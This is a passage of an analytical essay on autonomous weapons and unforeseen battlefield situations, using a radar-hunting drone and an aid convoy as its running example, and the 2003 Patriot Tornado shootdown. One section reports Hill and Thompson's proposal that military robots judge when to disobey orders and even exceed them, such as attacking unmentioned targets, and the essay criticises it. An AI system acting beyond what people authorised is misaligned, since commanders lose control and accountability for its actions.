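The weapon also had to be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Developers had to show through realistic testing that it would function as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The department counted unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, so it did not assume that limiting a weapon to specified conditions would prevent every surprise.

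The directive required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempted some, such as supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense could also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when a force is probably most tempted to use a weapon in unfamiliar conditions.

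The directive and the CCW draft limit the envelope differently. Under the directive's rule on time and area, a drone that searches 400 square kilometres for a day complies if its commander intended it to search that area for that long. The CCW draft would also require that the people responsible can adequately anticipate what the drone will do there. An American commander has to consider this too, because humanitarian law applies in any case, but keeping the drone within its intended limits doesn't show that its behaviour can be adequately anticipated.

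### How much do limits on area and time help?

Suppose that unforeseen combinations occur at random, at an average rate of 0.0001 per square kilometre per hour (an invented figure, since the real one is missing). A drone that searches 10,000 square kilometres for one hour would then meet one on average.

To find the chance of meeting at least one, imagine cutting the area and the time into a huge number of tiny pieces, each with the same tiny chance of containing a combination. The mission is free of them only if every piece is free of them. Multiplying all those separate chances together gives a figure that approaches e<sup>−rate × area × time</sup> as the pieces get smaller. The chance of at least one is whatever remains:

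P = 1 − e<sup>−rate × area × time</sup>

| Area searched | Duration | Expected number of unforeseen combinations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 3 minutes | 0.000005 | 0.0005% |
| 100 km² | 1 hour | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 km² | 24 hours | 0.24 | 21% |
| 400 km² | 24 hours | 0.96 | 62% |

On the largest mission the expected number is 0.96, but the chance of meeting at least one is 62% rather than 96%, because about a quarter of such missions meet two or more. When the risk is small, it is almost exactly proportional to area and to time. A planner who does not know the true rate therefore still knows that a quarter of the area carries about a quarter of the risk, other things being equal. This is the strongest argument for limiting area and duration, because the limits help even when nobody knows how dangerous the weapon is.

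A weapon may meet most unforeseen combinations of events without striking the wrong thing, and restricting its types of target should reduce the share that lead to a mistaken strike. The formula gives only the weapon's exposure to these combinations, so estimating the risk of a mistaken strike would also require an estimate of how the weapon handles them.

It also shows that dividing a long search into short ones doesn't reduce the total risk, which is a point against tight limits. Ninety-six one-hour missions over 100 square kilometres add up to the same exposure as one 24-hour mission over 400, so the chance that at least one of the 96 meets an unforeseen combination is again 62%.

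The force gains 95 more occasions on which a person can look at the latest information and decide whether to launch again. After a bad strike, it can ground the other drones. Most of that advantage disappears if the commander launches each new drone without checking anything, so limits on single missions need to come with a duty to reassess between missions. A force that wants fewer surprises overall has to search less or search in safer places.

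### Why nobody knows the true rate

Unforeseen combinations of events are much harder for a force to count than breakdowns, because nobody can list them in advance and somebody has to notice afterwards that one occurred. If the drone in the convoy example had run out of fuel before it struck, its log would have shown an uneventful flight with poor visibility and some jamming.

There is also no single rate of unforeseen events. The rate depends on the country, the season, the weapon and what its designers happened to think of, and it changes when the enemy changes.

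The formula also assumes that combinations occur independently and at a steady rate, but in war they cluster. An average rate of 0.0001 could come from a rate of 0.00002 on nine missions in ten and 0.00082 on the tenth, when an attack is under way. The overall chance of a surprise on the small one-hour mission would still be close to 1%, but it would be 0.2% on a quiet day and 7.9% during an attack, about forty times as high.

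For the large mission, clustering reduces the overall chance of meeting at least one unforeseen combination from 62% to 26%. But on the day of an attack, the drone should expect about eight such combinations and will almost certainly meet at least one, so the average is a poor guide for a commander who knows that an attack has begun. It would make more sense to include the state of the battle in the envelope and to shorten or forbid missions when jamming and smoke appear. Armies may resist such a rule because they are likely to want the weapon most on those days.

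### Who sets the limits, and how

Jan Maarten Schraagen, a Dutch researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term *bounded autonomy* for a middle way between full independence and constant supervision, in which the machine acts by itself but only within bounds that people have set. Approving a machine once for all uses therefore makes little sense, because the same drone may be acceptable over an empty sea at noon and unacceptable over a coastal town an hour later. People have to approve a weapon for a particular task and setting.

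Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, proposes a way to record such an approval. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), she considers operations that are too fast for human reactions, or so slow that nobody could stay attentive throughout. She models her proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. In an *advance control directive*, commanders would likewise set down what an autonomous system may do in a later situation. They could then do the careful thinking that the law expects before the operation begins, when there is time for it.

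Writing the limits down forces commanders to think about bad weather and lost radio links before the mission, and it leaves a record of what they considered. But in *Enough* (2004), Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued that living wills, the medical model for this approach, largely fail, in part because people cannot predict what they would want in an illness they have never had. They recommended that patients appoint somebody to decide for them instead. A patient's sister can work out what he would have wanted when the document doesn't fit the case. Nobody can do this for the drone over the convoy unless its operator can still reach it by radio.

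Advance control directives therefore suit situations that people can describe well but could not supervise, such as a salvo of missiles that arrives within seconds. They help much less with a combination of events that nobody thought to describe. A directive can include an instruction to hold fire in any situation it does not cover, but the drone would still have to recognise such a situation.

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Alexander Blanchard, Claudio Novelli and colleagues adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In climate research, the risk from a flood depends on the flood itself, who lives in its path and how well they can withstand it. Blanchard and colleagues want to break down the risks of autonomous weapons in a similar way. Assessors would place each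 risk in a matrix by likelihood and severity, and compare it with thresholds for what a community will tolerate.

This would allow regulators to treat a ship's defensive gun and a drone over a city differently without deciding whether "autonomous weapons" in general are acceptable. It would also make regulators state how much risk they accept, which general phrases about adequate anticipation don't require. The likelihood is the weak point, because a rate can be labelled "low" when it is actually unknown, and the people filling in the matrix may be the ones who want the weapon. Severity and exposure are easier to judge, so a cautious regulator could rely on those and treat the likelihood as high until somebody showed otherwise.

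Blanchard and colleagues propose that a forum of diverse stakeholders set the thresholds, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community at the international level. This matters because the people who live where the drone searches bear most of the risk, and those in an enemy's territory are the least likely to be included in the forum.

### Conditions can change after launch

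The main objection to relying on an operating envelope is that it describes conditions at launch, and people can enter the drone's boundary afterwards. An aid convoy may leave a flooded road and cross desert that was empty an hour earlier, or villagers may flee there from fighting elsewhere. The weapon has then stayed within every limit but is still in a situation its designers meant it never to face.

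The usual reply is to keep missions short, and geometry supports this reply more strongly than the exposure formula does. Suppose the drone searches a circle of 100 square kilometres and vehicles can travel at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction. A vehicle that enters the circle within 15 minutes must have started within 15 kilometres of its edge. To be sure that no convoy will arrive during a 15-minute mission, the user therefore has to know about traffic across roughly 1,300 square kilometres. A one-hour mission is four times as long but requires knowledge of about ten times the area, or 13,500 square kilometres. For a 24-hour mission, the user would need to know about traffic up to 1,440 kilometres from the circle's edge.

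These figures exaggerate the problem because real vehicles keep mostly to roads, but they show why a check before launch loses its value so quickly. Place matters as well as time, since little can arrive unexpectedly in open ocean within fifteen minutes, while in a town someone can walk out of a building.

Users can also keep watching after launch and call the weapon off if something changes, as long as they can see the area and reach the drone. Jamming may cut the radio link, and the smoke that blinds the drone may also block the view from the aircraft or satellite watching the area. A timer is a more dependable safeguard because it needs neither a view of the area nor a radio link, but it can end a mission only at a time chosen beforehand.

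An enemy is a harder problem than a lost convoy because it will study the envelope. If its commanders learn that the drones never search near roads, they can park their radars beside roads, which brings the fighting closer to civilians. They might also put a transmitter that imitates a radar on a civilian lorry so that a drone wastes its only missile on it, and then blame the other side for the deaths. Shorter missions give the enemy less time to react to each launch, but an enemy who watches for weeks can still learn the pattern.

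Each tightening of the envelope also makes the weapon less useful to the army. If a drone searches a small area for 15 minutes, in clear weather and with a working radio link, a remotely piloted drone could do most of the same work with a person choosing the target. Autonomy is most useful to an army on long searches over large areas where the link has failed, which is also where an envelope gives the least assurance. Close-range missile defence is an exception, since the gun at sea is useful even within a narrow envelope because its crew could seldom react in time without it.

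## The case for designing systems to react to what nobody foresaw

An army that wants a weapon to search for hours without a radio link needs one that behaves acceptably after conditions have left the operating envelope. Marron and colleagues think engineers can build civilian machines with something like this ability. They accept that nobody can predict every event a machine will meet, but claim it can still handle an unpredicted event well the first time.

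People often cope with events they didn't foresee. Marron and colleagues point to a television picture from the 2011 tsunami in Japan, in which motorists meet the wave, make U-turns and drive away. Those drivers had probably never planned for a wave on that road, but they already followed a general rule to get away from danger, and they could tell that the wave was dangerous. Designers therefore don't have to foresee the specific event, as long as they expect dangers of some kind and give the machine a way to recognise them. Enabling the machine to recognise danger is by far the harder task.

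The claim is part of a wider programme set out in *Autonomics*, where Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) called for a shared engineering foundation for autonomous systems, including languages for describing what a machine should do, better simulators, and methods for combining hand-written rules with machine learning. One of their examples is a valet-parking robot, whose customers could fairly ask whether it would notice a child left in a car or a pet asleep underneath, and what it would do next. Developers cannot list all such questions, so they need grounds for trusting the robot in conditions nobody has specified.

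Marron and colleagues based their design principles on discussions with scientists and other professionals and on a student workshop. They illustrate the principles with examples of self-driving cars and delivery robots but report no experiment. The paper does not discuss weapons, so what follows about the radar-hunting drone extends its ideas to a new case.

### General rules of behaviour

The first principle is to give the machine rules that use abstract concepts, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Engineers then define what each concept means for a particular machine. For a car on a highway, slowing down means reducing speed, but for a delivery robot in a factory yard it may mean stopping.

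For the drone, the equivalent would be to hold fire and keep circling. This rule carries over to weapons better than almost any other, because a drone that has waited can usually still strike later, while nobody can undo a strike. The rule would have saved the aid convoy if the software had classified the situation as one it could not interpret. But waiting can be dangerous, because a real radar might guide a missile at a friendly aircraft in the meantime. A ship's gun facing an incoming missile has no time to wait.

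Two other rules on the list are to get away from danger and to find shelter when under attack. An enemy who learned that the drone followed these rules could fake an attack to drive it off or herd it towards anti-aircraft guns.

*Probing* means acting to find out more. A delivery robot can gently prod a large object in its path to learn whether it is an empty cardboard box. The drone could look at the mast from another angle, fly below the smoke, or listen for radar signals, which a telephone mast does not send out. A radar crew can defeat the last method by switching off its transmitter. If the delivery robot guesses wrong, it dents a box, but the drone cannot gently prod a truck, so it can probe only with its sensors.

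Marron and colleagues also want machines to monitor themselves, unlike a fly that keeps trying to escape through a window pane. A machine should detect that it has been in the same state before, and it can search its logs for actions that worked in similar situations. A weapon's logs, however, are a poor guide to what worked. If the drone dives on a mast and the signal stops, the log looks much the same whether the drone destroyed a radar or an aid agency's transmitter, so software that learned from such logs would count a wrongful strike as a success.

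A machine can reduce surprises by looking ahead, as a car does with a high-mounted camera or a robot does by simulating the next few minutes. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes this kind of prediction as a tree in which the machine's possible actions alternate with everything the environment might do in response. The tree grows exponentially. If a drone has three possible actions at each step and its surroundings have four possible responses, ten steps produce 12<sup>10</sup>, or about 62 billion, possible futures. Programs that play chess or Go explore only a sample of the branches, which they can do because the rules of the game are fixed. An enemy isn't bound by such rules and can make a move that is not on the tree. Looking ahead still helps with simpler questions, such as how far a convoy seen ten minutes ago could have travelled.

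Finally, designers should prepare alternatives. A taxi that cannot finish its journey should take the passenger to a railway station or call another taxi. The drone's camera was such a backup for satellite navigation, but a backup is much less useful if another safeguard also depends on it.

### Knowledge of the machine and its surroundings

The second group of principles covers the information a system should keep about itself and the world. Every part of the software should have access to an up-to-date record of which sensors exist and whether they work. Even this routine record-keeping could have changed the outcome for the convoy.

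Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of the vehicles with tall masts in the area belong to aid agencies and the rest are radars. A working camera misses the emblem on 5% of the aid trucks. If the camera has a clear view and detects no emblem, the chance that the vehicle is an aid truck falls to

0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) = 2.1%.

If the camera shows only smoke, not seeing an emblem is no evidence either way, and the chance is still 30%. Software that does not distinguish "no emblem" from "no view" will treat a 30% risk as a 2% risk. An enemy can lay the smoke but would find it hard to stop the drone from detecting that its camera is blocked, so this principle carries over well.

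Marron and colleagues would also give systems general knowledge of the physical world, for example that people walk no faster than a certain speed and that boxes on the floor don't move by themselves. The drone could use such knowledge to reject a false satellite signal that would place it 20 kilometres from where it was a second ago. An enemy can get around this by shifting the false position slowly. Knowledge of human habits is even less reliable, because a radar crew can copy the speed and spacing of an aid convoy.

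Machines can also gather information while operating. A car can look up a snowstorm on its route, and the drone could receive the latest convoy routes from aid agencies. Those routes would probably be the most useful information it could have, but jamming can block the messages. An enemy could also protect its own radars if it managed to forge them.

Sharing what machines learn is riskier for weapons than for cars. A car that shares a sighting of strange farm machinery may help the next car handle its first encounter better. But if a drone mistakes a telephone mast for a radar and shares the record, the rest of the fleet may strike similar masts before anyone has inspected the first. A person could check each new entry before the fleet receives it, which would slow the learning but remove much of the danger.

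### Help from people and other machines

The third group of principles treats the machine as part of a society, in which people should settle responsibilities in advance. For example, they should decide whether the taxi company, the passenger or the passenger's employer arranges other transport if an autonomous taxi breaks down on the way to an important meeting. This is no less useful for weapons. An army can decide who passes on notices about aid convoys and who may call off a strike.

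Imitating others is safer for some actions than for others. A car alone in an empty lane beside a long queue should probably join the queue, because the other drivers may have learned that the lane is blocked. A drone that copies another drone's withdrawal loses, at worst, a chance to hit a radar, but one that copies a strike may repeat a mistake and kill the people who came to help the first victims.

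Having robots ask for help is standard practice in robotics, and military researchers have worked on it. The U.S. Army's *Army Research Enables Robots to Learn New Concepts* (2023) describes a model, first announced in 2021, that lets robots ask soldiers clarifying questions. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for Soldiers* describes another project, which could let a combat vehicle learn from its remote driver how to handle unfamiliar conditions. Both depend on contact with a person, which a jammer may have cut off in the convoy example.

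A machine may also need help without detecting that it does, so Marron and colleagues want passers-by to be able to warn a car of danger ahead. In the convoy case, the best-informed passer-by is the truck driver. But if the drone accepted a stop signal from anyone, the radar crew would send one too. If it accepted signals only from its own operators, the driver could not stop it. The protective emblem is an old compromise that needs no password and works to the extent that armies respect the law against misusing it and the drone can detect it.

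Cars can broadcast their planned routes, and a factory robot can signal its next movement so that people can work safely beside it. But a drone that announced its next strike would also warn the radar crew. Humanitarian law requires warnings before attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit, but commanders can issue those for a whole area. Drivers negotiate with each other to get out of the wrong lane, whereas for drone strikes, negotiation is a task for commanders and aid agencies before the mission. Drones can easily keep records, although one that destroys itself in a strike also destroys any record it has not yet sent.

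Individually, the principles that give the drone more reasons not to strike carry over fairly well from delivery robots to weapons. Their main weakness is that an enemy can trigger them on purpose. Principles that might lead to a strike, such as copying others or learning from shared records, are much more dangerous because a weapon, unlike a delivery robot, often cannot correct its mistakes.

### When two general rules conflict

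General rules cover many situations, so two of them will eventually conflict. *Challenges in Modeling and Unmodeling Emergence, Rule Composition, and Networked Interactions* (Marron, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical car that must always obey red lights, always obey the police and always put human safety first. If a police officer waves the car through a red light, it cannot obey both the officer and the light.

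Some overlapping demands can be met together. A car can signal and slow down at the same time, or keep within several speed limits by obeying the strictest. Where only one action is possible, designers can set an order of priority, for instance that a police instruction outranks a red light and human safety outranks both.

Suppose the drone has one rule to hold fire when the situation is unclear and another to protect friendly aircrew. It detects a mast in the smoke that may belong to a radar, and a friendly aircraft will come within range in four minutes. If the rule to hold fire takes priority, the drone waits. The commander can know in advance that it will wait, and can send the aircraft another way, whether or not waiting is the right choice.

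The order of the rules doesn't determine how unclear a situation must be before the first rule applies. If any doubt is enough, the drone will never fire, just as a car that put human safety first without limit would never drive. Designers have to choose a threshold, and much depends on it. The order also doesn't help when the same rule supports both sides, as when "Protect human life" covers both the aircrew and the people in the convoy.

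Designers who settle priorities two at a time can also end up with priorities that run in a circle. Suppose they rank a drone's obeying an order to return above escaping an attack, escaping an attack above staying clear of towns, and staying clear of towns above obeying an order to return. Each choice is defensible, but if the drone is ordered to return while under attack, with a town in the way, no rule comes first. A single ranked list prevents such circles, but only by overruling the designers' judgement about at least one of the pairs.

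Designers can give rules numerical weights instead of ranking them in a strict order, but weighted rules can tie. Isaac Asimov, whose laws of robotics Marron and colleagues mention as an example of general rules, describes such a tie in his 1942 story "Runaround". A robot on Mercury has a weakly worded order to fetch selenium and an unusually strong drive to preserve itself. Near the dangerous selenium pool the two balance, so the robot keeps circling at a fixed distance. Engineers would notice a tie between two rules in testing, but ties among many rules are harder to find.

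Checking every pair of rules soon becomes impractical, since a system with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs. The 2023 paper suggests sorting rules into groups, with detailed checks inside each group and a general policy for each pair of groups. With ten groups of twenty, engineers would have 1,900 pairs of rules to check in detail and 45 general policies to write. Each policy would have to suit 400 pairs of rules that nobody had examined individually.

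*Preparing for Super-Reactivity* (Harel and Marron, 2024) proposes software that would look for such conflicts early in development. It would automatically record which rule takes priority when that is clear, and ask the engineers when it is open to question, such as what a car should do if the leader of its convoy breaks the speed limit. In small trials, ChatGPT sensibly described how traffic would flow around a stalled car, but it also suggested that cars stuck behind the stalled car might never be able to change lanes, even though the light stayed green and no new traffic arrived. The trials illustrate the idea but do not measure how many conflicts such a tool would find.

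The proposal also excludes decisions that a machine makes while running. It would help people settle more conflicts beforehand, but it does not address the ones they miss. In 2019, Harel and colleagues had already doubted that people could prescribe how a machine should balance competing goals in every situation. They noted that courts often argue at length over whether one person's decision in one situation was right.

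### Machines that adapt to damage and wind

Engineers have made more progress with unforeseen physical disturbances. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2021), announced a programme called Learning Introspective Control (LINC), partly because military forces keep modifying vehicles in ways their designers could not have anticipated. Tech Briefs' *LINCing on the Charles River for AI-Enabled Safety Control Tests* describes one of the programme's examples, a truck that bursts a tyre and begins to fishtail. A very skilled driver may recover, and LINC aims to let a machine do the same without having practised for that particular accident.

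An adaptive controller predicts how the vehicle will respond to a command, compares the prediction with what the sensors measure, and corrects its commands. If it commands a turn of 10 degrees a second and the vehicle turns at 6, it can make the next command about 1.7 times as large. A burst tyre, a heavy load and a patch of ice all produce a gap between the predicted and the measured movement, so the controller can respond to causes that nobody listed, without having to identify them.

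Researchers tested LINC methods on US Army robots at Sandia National Laboratories, according to DARPA (2024). The aircraft company Aurora and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a version for land, sea and air vehicles in late 2025 (Defense Advancement's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI-Enabled FALCON Control Technology*). In earlier trials, an uncrewed boat completed its missions despite various disturbances (Defense Advancement's *Aurora's Adaptive Control Architecture Tested on the Water*). Successful demonstrations show that a method can work, but not how often it fails.

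Tests of drones in wind provide firmer measurements. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller trained on only 12 minutes of flight data. In a wind tunnel, in winds of up to 43.6 kilometres an hour, the drone followed its path substantially more accurately than leading alternatives. It also coped with wind conditions that were not in the training data. This is good evidence that a machine can handle some unforeseen conditions on first encounter, as Marron and colleagues claim.

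It is much weaker evidence about choosing targets. When a drone drifts off course, its sensors detect the error within a fraction of a second, and the controller can try again. But if the drone mistakes an aid truck for a radar, there may be no such signal until after the strike, or at all. Better flight control could even make matters worse in the convoy example, by keeping the drone on course through a storm that would otherwise have ended its mission.

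Allen Ren, Anushri Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask for Help*, used a statistical method to set the level of uncertainty above which a robot asks a person what to do. The method guarantees a chosen rate of success, but only if new tasks statistically resemble those used to set the threshold. An unforeseen combination of events may well violate that condition.

### Resilience engineering

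The researchers who founded resilience engineering in the 2000s started with people and organisations, asking both why hospitals and control rooms sometimes fail and why they usually cope with surprises. Erik Hollnagel, one of the founders, described four abilities that such organisations need: to respond to events, monitor what is happening, learn from experience and anticipate what may come. These abilities overlap a good deal with the principles of Marron and colleagues.

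David Woods, another founder, distinguished *robustness* from *graceful extensibility* in a 2015 paper on four concepts of resilience. A robust system copes with a known range of disturbances, while a gracefully extensible one can stretch to handle surprises beyond that range, usually by drawing on reserves of staff, time or fuel. A drone that is robust to smoke and to jamming separately may still fail abruptly when they coincide, because robustness to each does not make it extensible.

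For the drone, a reserve might be enough fuel to wait for the smoke to clear, or an operator with time to answer a question. Reserves can run out, which Woods and Matthieu Branlat (2011) called *decompensation*, one of three common patterns in the failure of adaptive systems. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones and takes three minutes to answer each question. The operator copes easily on a quiet day, but during an attack all 20 drones may send questions at once, and the last answer will take an hour to arrive. An enemy can cause this overload deliberately.

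Much of the evidence in this field comes from case studies, which are better for explaining how people adapted than for measuring how much a particular design would help. Most of these studies concern organisations in which people can change the plan when something surprising happens. With an autonomous weapon, people can't do this at the moment of the strike, so the findings support keeping an operator within reach more strongly than they support leaving the machine to adapt alone.

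### Should military robots improvise?

Some officers want machines to do much more than hold fire in situations they cannot interpret. Hill and Thompson (2016), both then at the US Army War College, argued in *Five Giant Leaps for Robotkind* that war requires improvisation and that the United States should develop effective autonomous weapons before its adversaries do, and they proposed five tests.

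- In a hostage rescue, robots would have to tell friend from foe, and work faster and with fewer mistakes than the best human teams.
- Scattered robots without communications would have to form working teams, as American paratroopers did behind the Normandy beaches in 1944.
- Robots would have to modify or build equipment to solve a problem that nobody had anticipated.
- Robots with the wrong organisation or equipment for a task would have to find new ways of fighting.
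- Robots would receive orders that did not suit the situation and would have to judge when to disobey.

Hill and Thompson are right that soldiers improvise. In Normandy, for example, American crews fitted tanks with devices that broke through the hedgerows. But soldiers who improvise still have legal duties, and their commander can question them about their intentions. The ICRC thinks the law requires the person who launches a weapon to anticipate its effects, which is hardly possible if the machine may invent new ways of fighting. The researchers' own sponsors seem to feel this tension. Army scientists want machines that adapt to changing battlefield conditions, but they recently found a way to make such learning more predictable, according to Lab Manager's *Army Research Leads to More Effective Training Model for Robots*.

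The test of disobedience combines two different abilities. One is to refuse an order that is illegal, immoral or too risky, as the drone would if it abandoned its strike on the convoy. The other is to go beyond an order to achieve a greater gain, such as by attacking a command post that nobody had mentioned. An army could allow the first and forbid the second. It would give up some of the military advantage that Hill and Thompson want, and it would still have to accept that a refusal can lead to deaths. But it would not have to answer for attacks that no person had authorised.

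### How does a machine recognise that it does not understand?

A rule to slow down when the situation is "not understood" takes effect only when some part of the software classifies the situation that way. Marron and colleagues leave this classification to "separate definitions", which sort sensor data into categories such as danger, attack and not understood. Critics can reply that this only moves the problem, because defining every situation that the machine will fail to understand would require the complete list that everyone agrees is impossible.

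Harel and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a simpler example. A car might use one steering method on a clean road and another on sand, but designers must also build a component that decides which kind of road it is on. Sifakis still regards adapting to entirely new situations as the hardest kind of adaptation, because the machine must detect gaps in its own knowledge.

One partial answer is to let software record an object's properties without having to assign the object to a class. Marron and colleagues imagine a program that treats any creature with big eyes, big teeth or the ability to crawl as dangerous. It could respond to a snake it had no name for, but it would also flee from a baby, which has big eyes and crawls. Designers still have to choose the properties without knowing what the machine will meet, but the program would not have to classify the baby as a snake. Over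 the convoy, such software could record "vehicle with a tall mast, emblem not visible" and leave open whether it is a radar.

The objection therefore does not defeat the case for such systems. A person can notice that something is wrong without being able to say what, and a machine might likewise detect that its data fit none of its categories. The convoy is a harder case because the data did fit a category, radar. A rule for confusing situations protects the convoy only if the software can treat missing evidence as a reason for doubt.

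## The case for comparing machines with people, and what recorded failures show

Soldiers do not reliably treat missing evidence as a reason for doubt either. A tired crew looking through smoke at a tall mast may well mistake it for the radar they were sent to find. Some people therefore argue that autonomous weapons should be judged by comparison with soldiers. They point out that armies send soldiers to war even though no soldier can foresee every situation, so it is unreasonable to reject a weapon merely because it will sometimes make a mistake in a situation nobody foresaw. They would judge the weapon by whether it makes more mistakes, or worse ones, than the people who would otherwise do its job.

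The argument has moral weight because it is about the people at risk. If drones would wrongly hit one aid convoy a year and human crews would hit three, an army that insists on human crews accepts two more wrongful strikes a year. The ICRC rejects such comparisons because it thinks the law depends on what the user can anticipate at launch, but a driver in the convoy might reasonably care more about how often convoys are hit.

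### How people decide in combat

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on his decisions. Human Rights Watch, for example, imagined a soldier who comes across children with toy guns, sees the fear on their mother's face and understands that they are playing. In Heller's more realistic version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently watched a friend die. The fighting is loud and close, and the children are fifteen-year-old boys. This soldier could easily mistake the mother's fear for anger and the toys for weapons.

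Heller supports this with a long review of experiments. In one, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. In another, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who either held a gun or were trying to surrender. Anxiety nearly doubled the share of wrong decisions, to almost 20%. American cadets mistook tools for guns more often after they had seen pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. Holding a gun also makes people more likely to see one in someone else's hand.

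One of the experiments resembles the problem of conflicting evidence about the convoy. Researchers showed operators of the Patriot air defence system a series of aircraft whose behaviour pointed partly to a friend and partly to an enemy. How many mistakes the operators made depended on when the misleading sign appeared, because they relied on early signs and did not change their minds when later ones conflicted. Engineers can write software that gives the same answer whatever order the evidence arrives in.

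Heller finds little evidence that better training reduces bias. In a realistic simulation of a ship's air defence, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had come to a similar view. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of its target, even if it is destroyed as a result. It also has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement. Arkin did not expect such robots to be perfect, only to behave better than soldiers do. In 2015 he called a ban on autonomous weapons premature because they might reduce civilian casualties.

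The point about self-protection is good, but many weapons exist to protect people, and the time pressure they face is real whether or not the machine can feel it. If designers set a ship's gun to fire early at incoming missiles, they have deliberately programmed it to act in haste.

Heller's evidence also has a large gap, because the experiments he cites tested only people. Without comparable results for machines, he relies on a forecast, which may be correct, that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers, given how quickly sensors and AI are improving.

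Most of the experiments also concern familiar human failings such as tiredness, fear and prejudice. They say much less about how people cope with something entirely new, where they may have an advantage over machines, and an overall error rate can hide this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine errs in 1% of ordinary encounters and 30% of unforeseen ones, while a crew errs in 3% and 10%. If 5% of encounters are unforeseen, the machine's overall error rate is

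0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%,

and the crew's is 3.35%. If 15% are unforeseen, the machine errs in 5.35% of encounters and the crew in only 4.05%. The machine is the better choice as long as fewer than about 9% of encounters are unforeseen. A trial that happened to leave those encounters out would make the machine look three times as good as the crew. So comparing machines with people doesn't get around the problem of unforeseen combinations, because the result depends on how often they occur, and nobody knows that rate.

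### Identical machines can fail together

Paul Scharre, who helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, accepts that machines may outperform people in normal conditions, but he worries about what happens once a machine starts to go wrong. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a system could do before a person can correct it. That harm depends on how powerful the weapon is, how many shots it carries, how far it can travel and how long the correction takes.

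He compares weapons that hunt radars. The HARM, an American homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours but can hit only one target. An autonomous drone with several missiles, like the one in the convoy example, might search for 8 to 24 hours and keep striking until it ran out of missiles. If all three used the same faulty software, the HARM would probably do the least damage and the drone the most.

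Every other drone of the same type would also have the fault. People are more varied, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same mistake at once. He therefore warns that a fleet of autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe even if each one failed less often than a human-controlled weapon.

In an invented example, 100 human crews and 100 identical drones each have the same 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong on any given day. The crews go wrong independently, and each stops after one wrongful strike because somebody notices. The drones go wrong only under one combination of conditions, which arises on average once in 1,000 days and affects all of them at once.

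| Over 1,000 days | 100 crews | 100 drones with one missile each | 100 drones with four missiles each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful strikes | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Expected days with a wrongful strike | 95 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrongful strikes on the worst day | usually 2 | 100 | 400 |

The expected number of wrongful strikes is 100 for both the crews and the drones with one missile, so failing together does not by itself raise it. The number rises to 400 only when each drone can repeat its mistake before anyone stops it.

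The expected harm can go up even if the number of strikes does not. A hundred strikes in one day would overwhelm a hospital that could treat the victims of one. A government that might accept one strike as an accident could take a hundred for the start of a war. If the harm done on any day grows with the square of the number of strikes, ten strikes do a hundred times as much harm as one. Over 1,000 days, the crews would then cause about 110 units of harm, and the drones with one missile would cause 10,000. The square is an arbitrary choice, but the drones do more harm under any rule by which harm grows faster than the number of strikes.

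A cap on engagements, as in the CCW draft, would help, since limiting each drone to one missile removes the fourfold increase in the table. An army can also send drones out a few at a time and ground the rest after the first bad strike. It could run different software in different drones, although it would then have more software to test. Identical machines have one advantage, which is that engineers who find a fault can correct it in the whole fleet at once, as they could not with 100 crews.

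Scharre's contrast may also be too favorable to people. Crews who learn from the same manual and follow the same rules can make the same mistake, as the history of the Patriot suggests.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are far more objects to confuse with one another. The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode.

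That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident followed, and the Army came to trust the system more than it should have. He warned against this in 1992, but his warning had no effect.

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Several things had gone wrong at once, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry.

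- The Tornado's identification system, which answers electronic queries from friendly forces, had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of who was flying nearby.
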